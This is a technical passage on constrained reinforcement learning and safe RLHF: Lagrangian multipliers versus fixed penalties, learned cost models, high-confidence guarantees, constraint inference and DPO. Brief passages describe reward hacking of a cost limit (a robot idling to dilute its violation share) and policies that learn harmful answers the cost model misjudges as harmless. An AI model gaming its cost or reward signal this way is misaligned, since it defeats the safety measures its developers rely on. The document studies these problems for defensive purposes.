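where η is a small step size. If the robot exceeds the limit, λ rises, and if the robot stays below it, λ falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

The designer can calculate the right penalty weight λ for the delivery robot. When λ is below 4, the robot does best with p = 1, and L is 6 − 0.99λ. When λ is above 4, it does best with p = 0, and L is 2 + 0.01λ. The robot's best score is therefore lowest at λ = 4, where it is 2.04, the same as the return of the best feasible policy. But all policies tie at λ = 4, so the designer cannot use the weight alone to choose among them.

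Suppose that in training η is 0.1 and the robot relearns its best policy after every update to λ. At first λ is 0, and the robot takes the wet route on every delivery. Its cost exceeds the limit by 0.99, so λ rises by 0.099 per round. After 41 rounds λ passes 4, and the robot switches to the dry route. Its cost is now only 0.01 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.001 per round. From then on, the robot spends about 99 rounds on the dry route for every round on the wet one.

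The robot crosses 1% of the time on average over many rounds, as the owner wanted, but it never follows a policy of crossing 1% of the time. If the designer stops training and installs the current policy, the robot will either always cross or never cross.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe the same behaviour in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible outside them. No fixed weights make it do this, and at the correct weights all policies tie. They therefore keep updating λ after training and include it in the state, so that the policy can respond to it. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the agent meets its limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible return, as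 long as some policy can meet every limit by some margin.

In real training, unlike in the delivery example, a network does not relearn its whole policy between updates to λ. While the policy is still adapting, λ keeps rising and can overshoot. The standard update responds to the accumulated violation. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) added terms for the current violation and for how fast it is changing, which damped the resulting oscillations and improved results on a safety benchmark.

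The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the damped and standard methods, even after considerable tuning. *CSPO* (2026) still treats overshoot and oscillation as problems to solve.

Researchers have also applied this approach to language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds the multiplier update to GRPO, which has worked well for training models in mathematical reasoning. *LACONIC* (2026) uses a multiplier to limit the average length of a model's answers. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can give longer answers to olympiad problems and shorter ones to simple arithmetic.

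*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) shows that if the multiplier settles at a positive value, the agent exceeds its budget at exactly the permitted rate. The delivery robot likewise uses its entire 1% allowance. If the owner would prefer no crossings and chose 1% only to be realistic, the limit does not express her preference.

### Stating how often an event may happen

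Fixed penalties become much harder to choose when a designer has several requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured this by training a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

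With only the marker requirement, several of the seven weights worked well. Adding the lava requirement meant training 49 policies, one for each pair of weights, and only two of them met both requirements and were good at reaching the goal. With all three requirements, none of the 343 policies met every requirement and was good at reaching the goal. A finer grid might have found suitable weights, but every run took 3 million training steps, and a fourth requirement would have multiplied the number of runs by seven again.

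Roy and colleagues use costs that equal 1 when an event occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The average cost is then the share of time steps on which the event occurs, so the designer can state the limit as a percentage, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time", without deciding how bad lava is compared with reaching the goal late. With costs on an arbitrary scale, researchers have sometimes had to train an unconstrained system first to find out what limit would be reasonable.

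Such costs also avoid the problem with bonuses. To require an event, the designer counts the steps on which it doesn't happen, so the cost remains a penalty.

Roy and colleagues tested five limits, adding one on speed and one on time spent off the ground. The Lagrangian method could satisfy each limit on its own. With all five, the character met the limits but failed to reach the goal. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a limit.

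The researchers then added a sixth requirement, that the character reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The character then met all the limits and completed the task. It learned faster when the multiplier for this requirement could also raise the weight of the ordinary reward, which gave small amounts for progress. The method also worked in a much larger game world with four limits and a success requirement of 80%, although training took up to 50 million steps.

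These results support setting limits rather than searching for weights, but they also show that a list of sensible limits can be incomplete. The designers had to add success as a requirement even though the main reward already favoured reaching the goal.

### The argument against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that designers should not use fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. They begin with a small problem that no penalty coefficient can solve:

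minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

One can think of cos x as a system's error and sin x as the harm it does, with x between 0 and π/2. Increasing x reduces the error but increases the harm, so the best choice is the largest x that keeps the harm within the limit ε. If ε is 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where the error is about 0.87.

A fixed penalty changes the problem to minimising cos x + c sin x. This expression equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Its graph forms an arch between those points, so the lowest value is always at one end. If c is below 1, the solution is π/2, where the harm is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the solution is 0, where there is no harm but the error is as large as possible. At c = 1, both ends score 1, while the correct answer scores about 1.37.

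This is worse than the delivery example, where the correct policy at least ties for the best score when the penalty is 4. The examples differ because the delivery robot can choose at random. In the cosine example, tossing a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 would give an average harm of 0.5 and an average error of 0.5, whereas the lowest error from any single x within the limit is 0.87. The cosine example is therefore most relevant when a designer must choose one fixed object, such as a network of a certain size.

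The Lagrangian method found the correct x for all eight values of ε that Ramirez and colleagues tried, but only with a damped update. Without damping, x oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end.

They also object that good coefficients take a long time to find, because a coefficient sets an exchange rate rather than a result. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using about half of its possible connections, and needed seven training runs to find a coefficient that brought the share within one percentage point of 50%. Training accuracy was above 99.9% in every run, so the experiment measures the effort of the search but not the harm done by a poor coefficient.

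In another experiment, penalties also reduced accuracy. The task was to separate 400 points into two classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty coefficients, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave averages between 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the Lagrangian method and 74% with the penalty coefficient that came closest to the target.

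They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient, since the multiplier settled at 1.83 and the nearest coefficients they had tried were 1 and 2.15. But a designer would not have known where to look, whereas a wide range of step sizes worked. The Lagrangian runs took only about 2% to 5% longer than the penalised ones.

Their remaining objection is about accountability. If the owner raises the delivery robot's limit from 1% to 2%, anyone reading the objective can see that she has relaxed it. But when an engineer lowers a penalty from 5 to 3.5, the change looks like routine tuning, even though the robot goes from never crossing the wet floor to always crossing it. A stated limit also gives people a figure to test the robot's behaviour against.

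Ramirez and colleagues concede several points to defenders of penalties. A penalty suits a preference that has no clear threshold. If the owner would accept a crossing whenever it saved more than five steps, a penalty of 5 expresses her wishes exactly and a 1% limit does not. Fixed penalties are also easier to program and often work well enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when the algorithm estimates costs from small batches of data, and damping adds settings to tune. A system that meets its limits on the training data may exceed them on new data, though this is equally true of systems trained with penalties.

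Evidence also suggests that a well-chosen fixed penalty can be safer during training. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a simulated 60-kilogram walking robot with a tilt limit of about 10 degrees. With a fixed penalty, the robot exceeded the limit only three times in 25,000 time steps. With a basic Lagrangian method, it tilted by up to about 20 degrees. One possible reason is that the multiplier needs many updates to grow large enough, and the robot can exceed the limit in the meantime.

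Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's method, ROGER, recalculates the weights at every time step according to how close the robot is to its limits. With ROGER, the robot exceeded the limit once in 50,000 steps and learned to walk at 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 with the fixed penalty. They had found that penalty through a grid search in simulation, and a similar search on a physical robot could have caused many falls. ROGER trained a physical robot of the same weight in five trials without a fall.

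### Problems that limits do not solve

A limit controls only what the cost function counts, so reward hacking can affect a cost just as it affects a reward. If the owner follows Roy and colleagues and limits the share of time steps that the delivery robot spends on the wet floor, the robot could reduce this share by waiting in the depot, without making fewer crossings. In the delivery example, the penalty of 1 for each wasted step discourages waiting, but a smaller penalty might not.

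In some tasks, nobody can specify the cost function or its limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) proposes a way to learn both from people's preferences. Safe RLHF, a training method for language models, also learns its cost function from human judgements.

A limit may also be impossible to meet. Suppose building work closes the dry route for 5% of deliveries and the robot has to complete every one. It will exceed the 1% limit whatever it does, and λ will grow without end until the reward hardly matters. Ramirez and colleagues note that this endless growth is a useful warning sign. Roy and colleagues deliberately caused it by requiring their game character never to touch the ground, and the multiplier grew until learning broke down. They prevented the breakdown by rescaling the weights on the reward and the costs to always add up to 1. This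 kept training stable, but the requirement remained impossible to meet.

The lunar robot could only just meet its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second. Its targets were up to 2.5 metres away and its episodes lasted 10 seconds, so it had to move at the limit for the entire episode to reach the farthest ones. The robot trained with this kind of limit exceeded the maximum speed 11.6% of the time, compared with 22.7% for one trained without it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues call such limits strong preferences rather than guarantees, because the robot can still accept a small loss of reward to complete its task. Neither robot had to sacrifice much to stay within the knee torque limit, and training with limits reduced those violations from 13.9% of the time to 0.006%.

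A robot may meet a cost limit and still cause rare disasters, because the limit usually applies to an average. Suppose the cost is damage in euros, and the limit is an average of €1 per delivery. A robot that causes €1 of damage on every delivery meets the limit, and so does one that causes €10,000 of damage once in 10,000 deliveries.

Experiments with a simulated car in *Saute RL* show that safety costs can vary widely between episodes. During training with a Lagrangian method, the average cost per episode was 16.65, but the worst 10% of episodes had costs of at least 51 and the worst 1% had costs of at least 64. *Saute RL* proposes including the remaining safety budget in the state, so that the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs out. This reduced the average cost to 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had no cost. The car's task score fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.81.

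A designer who limits the worst cases may have to accept much poorer performance in some tasks. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measures the worst cases with *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst share of episodes, such as the worst tenth. In four locomotion tasks, policies often produced episodes that were both safe and successful. In four navigation tasks, safe episodes either achieved little or were too rare to keep down the average cost of the worst tenth.

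*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the limit on a language model's average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Under *first-order stochastic dominance*, the chance of exceeding any given cost must be no higher than under a reference distribution. If the reference is a robot that causes exactly €1 of damage on every delivery, the robot with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing €10,000 of damage fails the test, even though both have the same average cost.

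## Learning a cost function from human judgements

The delivery robot's owner can count wet crossings in a log, but no instrument measures how much harm a chatbot's answer might do. Developers who want to limit that harm usually train a cost model on people's judgements. Judgements about which of two answers is more harmful are not enough on their own, because they don't set a zero point, and without one a limit such as "an average cost of at most 0" has no definite meaning.

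Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, solved this problem by asking annotators for labels as well as comparisons. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

### How a label fixes the zero point

An annotator first labels each answer as harmless or harmful. An answer counts as harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, including self-harm, privacy violations and financial crime. The annotator then ranks several answers to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a public dataset from a sister project, gives the example of a question about making methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe would be both helpful and extremely harmful, and separate rankings let annotators record both facts.

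The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels together. If annotators judged answer A more harmful than answer B, the loss for that pair is

−ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − ln σ(s_A · C(A)) − ln σ(s_B · C(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s is +1 for an answer with the label "harmful" and −1 for one with the label "harmless". The first term is the ordinary loss for a comparison. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

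Suppose A is harmful with a cost of 2, and B is harmless with a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to 4.07, because B now has a positive cost despite being labelled harmless. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between harmless and harmful, whose cost is zero. A cost of 2 then means there is about an 88% probability that people would find the answer worse than the borderline one.

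### A limit on the average

Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful policy whose answers all had a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead and used the Lagrangian method to adjust the weight on cost during training.

The average is harder to interpret than a single cost. Nine harmless answers at −1 and one very harmful answer at 9 average to zero. A policy can even produce harmful answers more often without raising the average, if its harmless answers receive still lower costs. Costs of 0 or 1, like those Roy and colleagues used for their game character, would avoid this.

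Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, through three rounds of annotation and training. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, a score calculated from people's pairwise comparisons of answers, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the standard formula, these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons against the original model.

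The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive weight. GPT-4 judged this comparison, which covered only the first round.

Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). The gain was small, and harm remained difficult to rank. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 82% of the harmless-or-harmful labels but only 61% of the harmlessness rankings. Annotators had to rank harmless answers above harmful ones, so they probably agreed even less often when both answers had the same label. The labels are therefore more reliable than the rankings as data for the cost model.

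### A guarantee with stated confidence

Safe RLHF steers the average cost towards the limit during training, but it does not test whether the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a test. Their method, HC-RLHF, gives a guarantee of the form

Pr(E[C] ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where E[C] is the average learned cost of the model that the method returns, τ is the limit and δ is the failure rate that the developer will tolerate. With δ = 0.1, at most one run in ten should return a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. This does not mean that nine answers in ten are harmless.

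HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts before training. It trains on the rest with a deliberately strict version of the limit, to improve the chance of passing the later test. It then measures the costs of the model's answers to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average,

sample average + t × (standard deviation / √m),

where m is the number of answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is at or below τ, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as a safe result because the developer can keep the old model.

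Suppose τ = 0, δ = 0.1, and the sampled answers have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 2. With 400 answers, the bound is −0.07 and the model passes. With only 100, the bound is 0.06 and the same model fails because the sample is too small.

In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials do not show how well the test rejects models that exceed the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 down to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

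The guarantee holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and it covers only the learned cost. If a policy has learned to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, testing it on new prompts will not reveal the problem, because the same cost model scores those answers too. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of answers correctly.

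HC-RLHF also drops the label terms from the loss and trains the cost model on comparisons alone, so the model's zero point does not mark the border between harmless and harmful. The statistical guarantee remains valid, but the developer cannot tell how much harm a given τ allows.

### The case for a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, training the cost model on labels without comparisons. The model is a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and answers to estimate the probability that an answer is harmful.

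One of their reasons is that comparisons can outweigh labels. In their example, two answers are both harmless, but annotators always rank the second as more harmful, and the first has a fixed cost of −0.9. If comparisons outnumber labels by about two to one, the best-fitting cost for the second answer is about 0.1, which wrongly classes it as harmful because it is above zero. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes a label term for each answer in every comparison, so comparisons cannot outnumber labels. With equal numbers of each, the best-fitting cost would be −0.45, which correctly classes the answer as harmless.

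Their evidence that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords is stronger. The model gave a positive cost to an answer that merely told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. Of 1,000 answers from their own trained model, it classified 230 as safe, and human experts agreed on 217. The new classifier marked 898 as safe, and the experts agreed on 842. About 94% of each model's safe classifications were correct, but the older model missed at least 625 safe answers. A limit on the older model's cost would therefore discourage many harmless answers. The new classifier also makes the more dangerous kind of error, because the experts judged 56 of the answers it accepted to be unsafe.

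Pandit and colleagues also object that the adaptive multiplier takes tuning and, as in the delivery example, meets the limit only on average over the course of training. They propose a fixed weight λ on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit d:

maximise J(π) − λ × max(0, J_C(π) − d).

This penalty differs from the fixed penalties that fail for the delivery robot because it is zero while the robot stays within the limit. If the robot may cross on at most 1% of deliveries, its score is 2 + 4p − λ × max(0, p − 0.01), where p is the fraction of deliveries on which it crosses. For any weight λ above 4, the score rises until p reaches 0.01 and then falls, so the best policy crosses on exactly 1% of deliveries.

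Pandit and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and R, a penalty weight λ of at least R/ε keeps the excess cost of the policy with the highest penalised score at or below ε. That policy also earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The bound on excess cost holds because the policy's penalised score is at least as high as that of any policy within the limit, so λ times its excess cost is at most R.

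The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight λ depends on the task. At λ = 30, all the answers in one test had costs in the safe range, but many became much less helpful. In theory, a larger λ should do no harm once the policy meets the cost limit. But training estimates the average cost from small samples, and these estimates can exceed the limit by chance, which may explain why the answers became less helpful.

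People compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new model 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On 120 prompts designed to get around safeguards, the new classifier scored 106 of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but this classifier had also guided the new model's training. The new method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so these results do not show that the fixed penalty itself helped. The proof behind the word "certifiable" covers average learned cost, not individual answers.

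### Applying the limit while the model writes

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and apply the cost limit when it generates text. Pandit and colleagues describe a version in which the model writes several candidate answers. A program subtracts λ times any cost above the limit from each answer's reward, then picks the answer with the highest result. This applies the limit to each answer separately. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer can exceed the limit only slightly.

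Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limit the average cost instead. Their method, LARA, first has the unchanged model write 20 answers to each prompt in a sample set. A program then searches for the multiplier λ that brings the average cost down to the limit. The search is easy because raising λ never raises the average cost of the ideal policy for that λ. To respond to a prompt, the model writes several answers and the program picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The method can also guide the choice of each word fragment, but then the link between λ and the average cost is only approximate.

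Keeping reward and cost separate lets developers change the limit without new judgements or retraining, and see what a stricter limit requires. For one model, a limit of −3 needed no penalty, −4 needed a multiplier of 0.6, and −4.5 needed one of 17. No multiplier could reach −5, because the model did not write good enough candidates.

These limits again have no fixed zero, because the cost model learned only from comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for one model and 0.8 for another, based on how each already scored. LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the generation-time methods they tested, but a model trained with Safe RLHF did better.

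When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, changing λ made little difference to the ratings. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but it is also possible that some reductions in learned cost do not make answers noticeably safer.

### Inferring limits from what people avoid

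A program can also learn constraints without asking anyone to judge harm. *Inverse constraint learning* uses demonstrations by skilled people to infer the limits they follow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for many settings, including random environments and groups of agents. The usual approach starts with a known reward and looks for behaviour that would have earned more but the demonstrators avoided.

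Suppose human couriers always take the dry route, which has a total reward of 2, although the wet route would have a total reward of 6. If the reward function is right, they must have a reason to avoid the wet floor that it doesn't include. They also never take a 12-step route through the car park, which would have a total reward of −2. This doesn't show whether the car park is forbidden, because the low reward is enough to explain why they avoid it.

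A typical algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward under its current estimate of the constraint. It then raises the cost of states that this policy visits but the demonstrators do not, and repeats both steps. The first policy takes the wet route, so the wet floor receives a high cost. The next policy takes the dry route, like the couriers, and learning stops. The car park never receives a cost, so the robot will drive through it in a building where that is the shortest way, even if the car park is off limits.

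The inference also depends on the reward being complete. Perhaps the couriers are allowed to cross the wet floor but would have to walk so slowly on it that they would save no time. Even if they dislike crossing it, any fixed penalty above 4 would explain their behaviour as well as a prohibition would. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposed keeping a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single estimate. The distribution can represent the uncertainty, but more evidence is needed to resolve it.

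Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, identified a further ambiguity. A driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position from which a crash is unavoidable, so a learner cannot tell from safe demonstrations whether the constraint is to avoid the tree or to avoid all such positions. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the algorithm learns to avoid all such positions. Those positions depend on the vehicle, so a constraint learned from a car with good brakes would allow a heavy lorry to drive too fast towards a tree, and one learned from the lorry would make the car needlessly cautious.

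Some methods need examples of unsafe behaviour to learn constraints, and collecting these can be dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate such examples in a learned model of the environment. Their method makes small changes to a safe demonstration that would increase its reward, and treats the results as evidence of what the demonstrator was avoiding. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. It assumes that demonstrators could not have earned more reward through small changes in their behaviour without breaking a constraint. If a courier failed to notice a short cut, the method may wrongly classify the short cut as forbidden.

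## Objectives as probability distributions over trajectories

A trajectory prior gives each possible course of behaviour a probability, and designers can use one in two ways. A *reference prior* describes existing conduct, such as that of human couriers or a pretrained language model, and the system's score falls when it departs from that conduct. A *preference prior* describes the outcomes the designer wants. The designer builds the system to expect those outcomes, and it acts to bring them about.

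The distribution "5% wet, 95% dry" can be used as either a preference prior or a reference prior. If it is a preference prior, the target is for the delivery robot to cross the wet floor 5% of the time. With a reference prior, the robot may cross it far more often than that when the reward is large enough.

### Reweighting a reference prior

With a reference prior π₀, the objective is the expected return minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the best policy for this objective, which developers commonly use to train language models on human feedback. Write π(ξ) for the probability that the policy produces trajectory ξ, and G(ξ) for the trajectory's return. The score is

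J(π) = Σ π(ξ) [G(ξ) − β ln(π(ξ)/π₀(ξ))],

where the sum runs over all trajectories. Since G(ξ) is the same as β ln exp(G(ξ)/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(ξ) ln[π(ξ) / (π₀(ξ) exp(G(ξ)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the inner denominator need not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution,

π\*(ξ) = π₀(ξ) exp(G(ξ)/β) / Z.

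The score then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each trajectory's prior probability by the exponential of its return divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the delivery robot example, β = 2 and the couriers take the wet route 5% of the time and the dry route 95%. The wet route returns 6, so its weight is 0.05 × e³, or about 1.00. The dry route returns 2, so its weight is 0.95 × e¹, or about 2.58. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 28% for the wet route and 72% for the dry one. This policy scores 2.55, compared with 2.20 for copying the couriers and 0.01 for always taking the wet route.

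The result is sensitive to β. The robot would cross on 7% of deliveries at β = 10, 74% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 0.5.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reward as evidence. Suppose an inspector approves every wet delivery but only 13.5% of dry ones. The ratio of these rates is e² to 1, where the exponent 2 is the difference in return, 4, divided by β. Out of 1,000 courier deliveries, the inspector approves all 50 wet ones and about 129 of the 950 dry ones, so 28% of the approved deliveries took the wet route. The couriers' habits are the prior belief, approval is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief.

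When an objective is stated as a probability distribution over trajectories, the designer has to choose a target distribution and get the system to match it, and either step can fail independently. The target doesn't have to come from a numerical reward. For example, to stop a chatbot from ever swearing, a designer can set the probability of every output containing a swear word to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. Matching the target doesn't require training either, because a program can let the base model write answers and discard the unacceptable ones.

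Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is a good framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that without the KL penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs, and that methods that match a distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Korbak adds in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of matching a distribution.

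The choice of framework may matter less in practice than it seems. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method proposed as an alternative to KL-penalised reinforcement learning has the same loss, up to a constant factor, as an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. In an earlier test, ordinary reinforcement learning had missed some of the 25 clusters in a target distribution. Deleu and colleagues traced this to rewards that didn't add up, along each trajectory, to the score of the finished object, which meant the algorithm was being trained towards a different distribution. With corrected rewards and some changes to the training data, a basic algorithm recovered the right one.

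### When chance affects the outcome

The derivation assumes that the policy can produce any distribution over trajectories. A language model can, because it chooses every word fragment itself, and so can the delivery robot, because its building is predictable. The assumption fails when chance also affects the trajectory.

Suppose the robot can also take a lift. The lift works half the time, for a return of 8, and jams the other half, for a return of −20, so the average return is −6. At β = 2, the formula multiplies the probability of a working lift by e⁴, or about 55, and the probability of a jam by almost zero. Averaged over both outcomes, the lift gets a factor of 27, compared with 20 for the wet route and 2.7 for the dry one. The route with the lowest average return gets the largest factor because the lift hardly ever jams under the reweighted distribution.

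Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that this calculation treats the system as if it could influence chance events at a price. It would then pay to remove the unlikely disasters from its own future. The remedy is to hold the probabilities of chance events at their true values and let only the action probabilities change. Those true values appear in both π and π₀, so they cancel in the KL divergence, leaving only the difference in how the two policies choose actions. The best policy in state s is then

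π\*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the *average* value of the possible next states, net of later KL penalties. The lift's factor falls from 27 to exp(−6/2), or about 0.05, so the robot avoids it.

This correction matters for much of the older work on planning by probabilistic inference. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) found that the earlier types of inference are adequate only in environments with little randomness.

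### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

The reweighting formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms gives the return in terms of the best policy:

G(ξ) = β ln(π\*(ξ)/π₀(ξ)) + β ln Z.

For the delivery robot, the first term is 2 × ln(0.28/0.05), or about 3.45, for the wet route and 2 × ln(0.72/0.95), or about −0.55, for the dry one. Adding β ln Z, which is 2.55, recovers the returns of 6 and 2. Someone who knew only β, the couriers' rates and the robot's rates could work out that the wet route returns 4 more than the dry one, but not what either route returns, because Z depends on both returns.

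Comparisons only need the difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this fact to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. Since ln Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a person prefers answer A to answer B, the loss for that pair is

−ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)]),

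where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and π is the language model in training. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises this loss over all the recorded choices.

Suppose the owner again considers a crossing as bad as 5 extra steps and picks the dry route in 73% of comparisons. The best-fitting difference in score is about 1 in favour of the dry route. With β = 2, the policy has to multiply the odds of the dry route by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises them from 19:1 to about 31:1. The robot's rate of wet crossings falls from 5% to about 3%. In theory, training a reward model on the same choices and then optimising against it with the same β would lead to the same policy.

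Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other answer less likely. The update is larger when the current policy's implied scores put the two answers in the wrong order. A simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. DPO also doesn't need to generate new text during training. It did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning method in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

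Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO does not restrict which preferences a model can learn, because any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry formula has an equivalent that corresponds to some policy. Developers no longer have a separate reward model to examine, but they can still calculate an answer's implied score from the probabilities that the trained model and the base policy give it. These scores contain an unknown constant for each prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt cannot be compared with a score of 1 on another. A separate reward model has the same ambiguity if people only compare answers to the same prompt. *From r to Q* (2024) extends DPO's theory from whole answers to individual word fragments.

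A more serious problem is that developers cannot use the implied reward to check the policy, because they calculate that reward from the policy itself. Every policy is optimal for its own implied reward. Suppose training goes wrong and the robot starts making wet crossings on half its deliveries. The implied reward for those crossings would then be high. With a separate reward model, a developer could check whether its reward for them is also high. If it is, the fault lies in the learned reward, and if it isn't, the fault lies in the optimisation. DPO has no separate reward model, so these two failures are much harder to tell apart.

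### Building a system to expect its goals

The formula J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*) connects reference priors to preference priors. Once the owner has worked out that the best policy crosses on 28% of deliveries, she could discard the couriers' records and the returns and just tell the robot to match that distribution. Three lines of research build objectives around target distributions like this one.

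*Control as inference* derives the target from a reward. In Levine's version, the designer adds a yes-or-no variable for whether each step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. (If some rewards are positive, subtracting a constant first keeps the probabilities at or below 1.) The program then infers which actions were taken, given that every step was optimal. Both of the robot's routes earn the same 10 for delivery, so only the cost of the steps matters. At β = 2, each step is optimal with probability e^−0.5, or about 0.61. The probability is 0.135 for four optimal steps and 0.018 for eight, a ratio of 7.4, the same as the inspector's. If both routes were equally likely beforehand, the robot would take the wet route 88% of the time.

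*KL control* penalises a policy by the KL divergence between its distribution over trajectories and a target distribution. The target is usually ordinary behaviour reweighted by the exponential of the reward, so the method has the same mathematical form as KL-penalised training of language models. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) traces the method to Emanuel Todorov's 2006 work.

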